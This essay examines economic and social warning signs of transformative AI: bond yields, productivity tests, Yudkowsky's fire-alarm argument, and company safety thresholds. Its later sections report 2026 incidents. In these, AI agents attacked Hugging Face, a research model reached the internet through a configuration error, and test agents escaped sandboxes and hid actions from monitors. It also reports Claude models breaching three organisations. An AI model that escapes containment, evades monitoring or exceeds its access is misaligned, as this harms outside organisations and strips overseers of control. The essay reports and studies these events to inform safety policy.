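| Productivity growth | Accelerates | Slowing |
| Capital's share of national income | Rises towards 100% | Rising modestly |
| Price of investment goods relative to wages | Falls at an accelerating rate | No acceleration |
| Capital stock relative to output | Rises rapidly | No rapid rise |

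Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* lists the rise in capital's share of income as one of two results, out of six, that pointed towards a singularity. The other four pointed away from it. Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports his conclusion as "not before 2100".

Nordhaus published the final version in 2021, before ChatGPT, and nobody appears to have repeated the full set of tests since. The productivity result may be the first to change. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who said in 2026 that higher productivity had led him the year before to raise his long-term estimate of interest rates. He called the increase modest, so it is far from the acceleration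 in Nordhaus's model.

The tests would give ample warning of a gradual singularity, in which capital's share of income creeps up for decades. Any one of them could give a false alarm, since recessions, taxes and the price of oil all affect productivity, but six results that changed together would be harder to explain away. An intelligence explosion that began inside a few AI companies could leave all six unchanged until its products reached the market.

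### The interest-rate argument

Interest rates could respond sooner, because they depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider AI that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. They argue that expecting either outcome should raise long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation:

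1. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow.
2. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save.
3. When fewer people are willing to lend, borrowers have to pay more.

The standard formula is

$$r = \rho + \sigma g$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is how much people discount the future (including the chance that they will not be alive), $g$ is expected growth, and $\sigma$ is how strongly people want to even out their spending over time. With $\rho = 1\%$ and $\sigma = 1$, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% takes the interest rate from 3% to 31%. Extinction works through $\rho$. If there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive next year, someone who lends $10 needs a promise of $20 to break even, so the interest rate has to be 100%.

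Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a blog post, where they put forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra into a fuller version of this model. Her estimates gave about a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The three also assumed a 15% chance that it would cause extinction. With these inputs, the model's 30-year real interest rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points to the rate. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely to arrive very soon.

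The rate has risen by about 1.15 points since 2022. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put it at 2.75%, the highest for 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. In the 2022 model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would have added 1.1 points. The similar size of the actual rise could mean that investors have started to expect transformative AI, but doesn't establish it.

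Christensen and Rudebusch found evidence against the idea that AI news has raised the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. By many estimates, this rate has risen about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its changes in the three-day windows around major AI releases. If AI news had caused the rise, much of it should have occurred in those windows, but each of their four estimates of the rate fell over them, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise and news from the Federal Reserve explained none, so they call the rise a puzzle.

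### What bonds did when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, by the economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025), is the most detailed study of these events. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bond yields from six weeks before each release to six weeks after. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks.

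Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi also drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and checked how often these produced equally large changes. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the fall was statistically significant for a window of three weeks either side of a release ($p = 0.04$), but not for six weeks either side ($p = 0.13$).

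They then separated good news about AI progress from bad, using the Metaculus question on the "first general AI system". The forecast date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought the date closer. No single release accounts for this pattern, though dropping some sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

Faster AI progress therefore coincided with lower yields, the opposite of what the interest-rate argument predicts. In the simplest model, each release lowered either investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the annual probability they assigned to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the growth forecast would fall by about 1.5 percentage points, a large part of normal growth. It is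 hard to believe that ChatGPT and its successors made investors that pessimistic about growth.

Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca give opposite results for how AI would affect interest rates, depending on how AI's gains are shared out. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) found that expecting transformative AI would raise rates substantially. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of his later paper. In the later model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets, while people who depend on wages expect to lose from AI, so they save more and accept a lower return on safe bonds.

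Growth could also make government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron note that tax revenue rises with growth much faster than government spending does. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt. Investors who became slightly more optimistic about AI would therefore accept lower yields. If that were the main reason yields fell around the releases, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen too, but Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this.

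Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that different kinds of economic growth could affect rates differently. For instance, if growth mainly brings new products, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may want to save for them, and rates could fall. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open-weight ones.

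Andrews and Farboodi make a fair case that investors take AI seriously. But people disagree about whether a rise or a fall in interest rates would be the warning, and until they agree, rates are of little use as an indicator. A real rate of 31% would be alarming on almost any theory, but a rate of 2.75% is much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed in 2023, because in some models rates stay low even during explosive growth.

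### Could investors be wrong?

Chow and colleagues trust the market mainly because correcting a mistake this large would be very profitable. Investors held about $17 trillion of American government bonds, whose value falls by about 4% for each percentage point that rates rise. If rates should have been three points higher, the bonds were worth about 12%, or $2 trillion, less than their price. Roughly half of that difference was in long-term bonds, so traders who saw the mistake could have competed for about $1 trillion.

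However, a trader who correctly predicts extinction cannot collect the profit. If AI became lethal overnight, prices would have no time to adjust. Chow and colleagues accept this, but reply that the objection requires both a very sudden takeoff and great scepticism about markets.

Another problem is that prices mainly reflect public information, so even perfectly rational traders could be unaware that AI research is accelerating. The best evidence of acceleration in 2026 concerned unreleased models, and Anthropic removed much of it from METR's report.

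Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise companies' profits, but it could also raise the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, and extinction would make shares worthless. In February 2026 an essay by Citrini, written as a memo from June 2028, imagined AI causing mass layoffs and a collapse in spending. Shares fell soon afterwards, though the connection is uncertain. Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look, but it may equally show that they react to vivid stories.

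### Revenue, adoption and jobs

Halperin said in the March interview that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in the previous year, while the American economy was growing by 2% or 3%. The two figures are compatible because AI started as a small share of the economy. If AI accounts for 0.1% of output and grows tenfold a year, it adds about 0.9% to output in the first year and 9% in the second.

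The earlier example also used tenfold growth, and it produced no four-year doubling. One company's revenue can grow because it takes customers from its rivals, and small businesses often grow at rates they cannot keep up. Halperin thinks it quite plausible that AI companies will keep growing very fast and produce a boom like that of the late 1990s, without economic growth coming close to 30%. Revenue growth is therefore an early sign, but often a false alarm. The revenue of all AI companies as a share of world output would be more informative, since at 5% or 10% the effect on economic growth would be hard to miss.

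Business adoption figures are easy to overinterpret. Surveys of whether companies use AI count a company whose staff occasionally consult a chatbot the same as one that has handed over its accounts to AI, so adoption could reach 100% while AI did very little of the work.

Employment is also an ambiguous sign, although Vinge expected true technological unemployment. Total employment can stay high while AI takes over many tasks, if the people it displaces find other work, and it can fall in a recession that AI did not cause. Labour's share of income is a measure closer to what Nordhaus's theory predicts. The Citrini essay's scenario is the extreme case, in which output rises while wages almost vanish. Halperin doubted that demand would collapse as the essay describes, because someone has to receive the income from whatever the economy produces. But a large share of that income could still shift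 from workers to owners.

### How late the figures would be

Economic data are hard to game. A developer can train a model on questions like those in a benchmark, but has no comparable way to raise world output without producing something people want.

The drawback of economic data is that it lags behind what AI can do. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* summarises a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year, at most about four years after the 20% mark. If businesses needed two years to put such AI to work, and statisticians needed another six months to measure the result, the 20% mark would appear in the data with no more than about eighteen months left.

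The delay could be longer if a company kept its best systems for its own research. National statistics would include its spending on chips, electricity and salaries, but they would not show that its research staff had, in effect, become a hundred times larger. AI research could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration while measured productivity barely changed.

Investment is the economic figure most likely to change first, because a company has to buy chips before it can run AI on them. In the interview, Halperin mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion, which he believed was the largest investment-grade bond in history. He thought such borrowing was probably already pushing interest rates up. But companies invest according to what their executives hope will happen. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid enormous amounts of fibre-optic cable for demand that took years to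 arrive.

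## Do people act on a warning sign when it appears?

An early and accurate warning sign is useless if nobody changes their plans because of it. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there is no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no moment when everyone will know it is time to act. He expected plenty of signs but thought all of them would be open to dispute, so people who waited for a clear one would wait until it was too late.

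### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky started from an experiment on how people react to smoke, reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968). The two psychologists asked students to fill in questionnaires, then let smoke into the room through a vent.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
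| One student and two actors who pretended not to care | 10% |

If three students had each behaved as a lone student did, the chance that at least one of them would report the smoke would have been

$$1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%$$

Five of the eight groups stayed where they were, even when the smoke made them cough. The students who did not report the smoke said afterwards that they had not thought it came from a fire. They had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two thought it was a gas meant to make them answer truthfully. Almost all said they had not paid much attention to the other people in the room.

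Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, sees only calm faces, and concludes that nothing is wrong.

### Evidence of danger and permission to react

Smoke from under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm bell, since most alarms are false. Yet people who ignore smoke will often leave when they hear a bell. Yudkowsky thinks this is because the bell creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish by walking out.

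On this view, a sign can make people think that danger is more likely, or make it socially acceptable to react to danger they already suspect. A benchmark score might be very good at convincing people of the danger but hardly make it more acceptable to react. To check which of the two they lack, he suggests that people who give AGI a 50% chance within some number of years, but feel too uncertain to act, imagine that everyone else gives the same 50% and considers action proper. If their hesitation disappears, it came from worry about what others would think, not from uncertainty about the date.

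### Breakthroughs that looked distant

Yudkowsky also argued that the evidence would stay unclear until very late. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Both men were among the best-informed people in the world on their subjects. Everyone else had even less chance of predicting these breakthroughs, because the date of a breakthrough depends on what the leading group knows.

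These are famous cases of surprise, so they can't show how often insiders are wrong. Other people said flight was fifty years away when it really was. Yudkowsky accepts this and concludes only that a listener learns very little from hearing "fifty years", because people say it whether the event is far off or close.

A forecaster can predict the same wait for AGI every year until it arrives without making a mistake. One reply to Yudkowsky compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the successful one, the expected number of rolls still needed is 20. If AGI depended on one insight with a 5% chance of arriving each year, a rational forecaster would say "about twenty years" every year until it arrived.

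Unlike the die, AI shows some of its progress gradually. The Wrights had no equivalent of Epoch's index or METR's time horizons, which have risen steadily. But nobody knows what score corresponds to superintelligence, and only the companies that built the newest models can see them, so outsiders still learn about them late.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were sure AI could not manage within two years. Only two answered, after a silence. One said a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said no program would reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, where scores were then 50% to 60%. The second forecast seems to have been narrowly right, since a program passed 90% in November 2019, about a year after the deadline. Researchers who struggled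 to say what AI could not do within two years had little basis for ruling things out over twenty.

A survey from the same period supports him. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked 352 researchers when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do all human work better and more cheaply. Those asked about "occupations" said in 121 years, while those asked about "tasks" said in 44. The first group had also estimated dates for particular jobs before giving their final answer, which may have made that answer later. Still, an estimate that changes by 77 years depending on how the question is asked is not a sound basis for deciding to wait.

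### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) agreed with much of Yudkowsky's essay but not with its claim that fire alarms work by making everyone feel free to leave. She pointed out that fire alarms often fail to get people moving. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in their seats even though a smoke alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when someone in a fire warden's vest told them to go. If Yudkowsky's account were right, both groups should have left when they heard the alarm.

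She thinks alarms work in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep and make an unbearable noise. They also give a cautious person something to cite besides private fear, and in schools and offices someone with the authority to order people out backs them up.

Grace also questions what the experiment shows. In an earlier study by the same psychologists, people heard someone having a seizure in another room. Those who thought others could hear it too were slower to help, even though nobody could see how they reacted, so embarrassment cannot be the whole explanation. It is also unclear whether the groups in the smoke experiment were unreasonable, since there was no fire and other people's calm is evidence that there isn't one.

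Later research on bystanders is more mixed. A victim can be more likely to get help from a group than from one person, even if each member of the group is less likely to act. If a lone person acts 75% of the time, and each member of a group of three acts independently 40% of the time, someone in the group acts in $1 - 0.6^3 \approx 78\%$ of cases. The psychologist Daniel Stalder re-analysed a review of many bystander experiments and found that when bystanders could not communicate freely, victims were more likely to get help from a group than from an individual. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* describes a study of security-camera recordings of 219 street conflicts in England, the Netherlands and South Africa. Bystanders intervened in almost every conflict, and more often when more of them were present.

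A street fight is much less ambiguous than smoke from a vent, though, and the evidence about superintelligence is more like the smoke. These studies suggest that people in groups hesitate mainly when they can't tell whether anything is wrong, so the studies are not evidence that people will respond promptly to a disputed benchmark.

Grace describes concern escalating gradually rather than being set off by a single alarm. For example, one person mentions a smell, another agrees, someone goes to look, and concern rises or falls as they compare impressions. She cites the ozone layer as a case of this. A few scientists worried first, an American scientific academy backed them in 1976, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Biologists likewise restricted some genetic experiments after a few of them raised concerns despite opposition, and in neither case did everybody suddenly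 agree.

Much of Yudkowsky's argument still holds. Grace does not claim that an undisputed sign will appear, and the signs so far have been disputed. Machines passed a five-minute Turing test, and four academics declared in Nature that general intelligence had arrived, but people did not agree on either point. Yudkowsky's distinction between evidence and permission also holds, although permission seems to come in degrees. By 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were writing papers about an intelligence explosion with Hinton and Bengio, which made the subject easier for others to raise.

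Yudkowsky's claim that people will remain stuck without an alarm is weaker, because societies have often acted on evidence that was still in dispute. But such action takes time to build. The international treaty to protect the ozone layer came thirteen years after the first scientific warning, in 1974. Grace herself suspects that this gradual process will produce coordinated action on AI too late. The delay also matters to the dispute between Etzioni and Kokotajlo over "ample time", because it adds to the time the work itself takes.

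### When a milestone stops counting

Disagreement also persists because people often decide a milestone means less once a machine reaches it, which can keep it from serving as a warning. Researchers complain that people stop calling something AI once a computer can do it. People thought chess required general intelligence until Deep Blue won, and that interpreting pronouns required common sense until language models could do it.

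Some of these revisions are correct, however. Suppose that in 1990 an expert was 80% sure that championship chess required general intelligence. Say that a program had a 2% chance of winning that decade if the expert was right and a 40% chance if chess could be played in some simpler way. After the win, the probability that chess requires general intelligence should be

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.02}{0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.4} \approx 17\%$$

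An expert who now says that chess never needed general intelligence is reasoning soundly. Yudkowsky defends such revisions on the grounds that people misjudge how hard tasks are for machines, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people overestimated most.

After a machine passes a test, the claim that the task turned out to be easy is more convincing when it is based on how the machine succeeded. For example, Deep Blue's engineers could explain its search, and Winograd scores fell when researchers reworded the questions. The claim is less convincing when the same system has passed many different tests, as general language models have, because it has to be true of each test separately.

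People who decide, after AI succeeds at a task, that the task didn't require intelligence after all seldom acknowledge what this implies about their judgment. If they were wrong about chess, then about working out what pronouns refer to, then about conversation, their sense of what requires intelligence is unreliable, and they should take less comfort from whatever AI still can't do. It is inconsistent to discount each success but still treat each remaining failure as proof that AGI is distant.

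### Deciding in advance

The proposed remedy for both problems is an if-then commitment, in which people decide in advance what they will do if they make a particular observation. Writing the commitment down makes it harder to reinterpret the milestone later. It also reduces embarrassment, since a university official who writes an evacuation rule months before a fire does not look frightened. Grace recommends building alarms of this kind for AI, with measurable benchmarks, an authority that people have agreed to respect, and specific precautions for specific organisations.

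AI companies have written responses to warning signs into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development, even if it never intends to release the model.

After a warning sign appears, OpenAI's leaders still decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Safeguards are adequate if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and no number defines "sufficiently". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the leaders can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

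### Astra crosses the line

In 2026, OpenAI's framework had its most important test so far. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it did. Given suitable tools, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing every stage. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

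OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days later. The framework allowed this because it requires safeguards, not a delay. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* reports that the company had judged its safeguards sufficient. These included stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also limited who could use the strongest hacking abilities, which it admitted would prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

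It is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused, because the attack on Hugging Face had already happened in July, and in August OpenAI cited both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. Axios reports that after the attack the company paused some training, including work related to Astra, while it improved isolation and monitoring. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident* attributes the tighter controls to the attack, although Astra took no part in it.

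An earlier case separates the two causes better. OpenAI recalls that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for more testing, stronger safeguards and work with outside experts. OpenAI mentions no accident that forced it to act. A threshold can apparently prompt precautions by itself, at least when they do not require the company to stop.

The Michael Dukakis Institute praised OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest, but objected that OpenAI had defined the "Critical" threshold, created the scale, and done the assessment itself. This is a serious weakness in a warning sign, because the company that loses from a delay also decides whether the threshold has been reached, and outsiders can't tell whether a rival's model would have reached the same level.

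Astra's designation also concerned hacking, so it shows how companies treat thresholds in general more than how they would treat a sign of superintelligence. AI self-improvement is the category closer to superintelligence, and OpenAI rated the model it released in November as High in it. Under the framework, that rating calls for safeguards before release but lets the company continue the research.

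### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, less than three weeks after the designation, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in response to this incident, not because a model had reached a capability threshold. It resumed training on 1 October, after a pause that The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts at 11 days.

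OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company moved training into an offline environment and used its strongest models to attack the barriers. According to results quoted by the Tribune, the attacking agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, escaped from their closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no easy route that would also let agents hide their actions from its monitors, and it repaired the weaknesses before resuming training.

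The Critical threshold already required adequate safeguards during development. If OpenAI's barriers had been as strong as it thought at the start of September, its agents should have found much less. The rule, set in advance, made the company look for safeguards, but the company learned how many gaps remained only after an incident.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified this. By then OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Eleven days was enough to fix known faults, but probably not to establish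 that no serious ones remained.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had made a stronger commitment than OpenAI's, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in February. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

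A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops and an equally capable, less careful rival continues, the world may be no safer. But several companies have models of similar ability, so none is likely to have a significant lead. The new condition therefore removes the obligation in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to neglect safety. The change also shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise that only it enforces.

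Anthropic had dropped a general promise to pause, but it did pause some work later that year, most likely because something had gone wrong. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

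### What governments did

Governments had no agreed threshold to react to. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an investigation that US Senator Josh Hawley opened in September in response to the attack. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordination on the speed of progress. Seventeen days later President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and external auditors, which the Associated Press covered in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and Trump had recently said that the United States would not slow down.

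The European Union, by contrast, postponed its duties on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The law that did so came into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a week after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Legislators had begun work on the delay long before the attack, so it was not a response to it, but it shows how little a legislative timetable can adjust to a warning sign that appears in the final weeks before a law takes effect.

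| Action in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Competition, not a warning sign |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | An incident, with the Critical threshold as a further reason |
| Anthropic pauses some tests and training (August) | Probably incidents |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's hacking abilities (September) | A pre-set threshold, with tighter controls after an incident |
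| OpenAI stops training its most capable models for 11 days (September) | An incident |
| Senate investigation of OpenAI (September) | An incident |
| White House accord (September) | Probably incidents and public pressure |

Incidents prompted most of the precautions, and they share some properties with Yudkowsky's alarm. Everyone hears about a break-in at the same time, and an engineer can propose a pause the next day without looking foolish. But an incident mainly shows how well a company contains its models, which is only loosely related to how close superintelligence is. Relying on incidents also works only while they are small enough to recover from.

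A threshold tied to the speed of AI research would more closely track what forecasters want to know, but it would need a rule for uncertain measurements. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was just under twofold, with a margin of error that extended well above that. If Anthropic had promised to act at twofold, its critics and executives could have cited the same report to disagree about whether the threshold had been passed. The commitment would have to state beforehand whether the company must act when the acceleration might have passed the threshold or only when it almost certainly has. OpenAI took the more cautious course in August, when it began strengthening safeguards on preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. Any company that wants its threshold to give early warning should commit to acting on such evidence.
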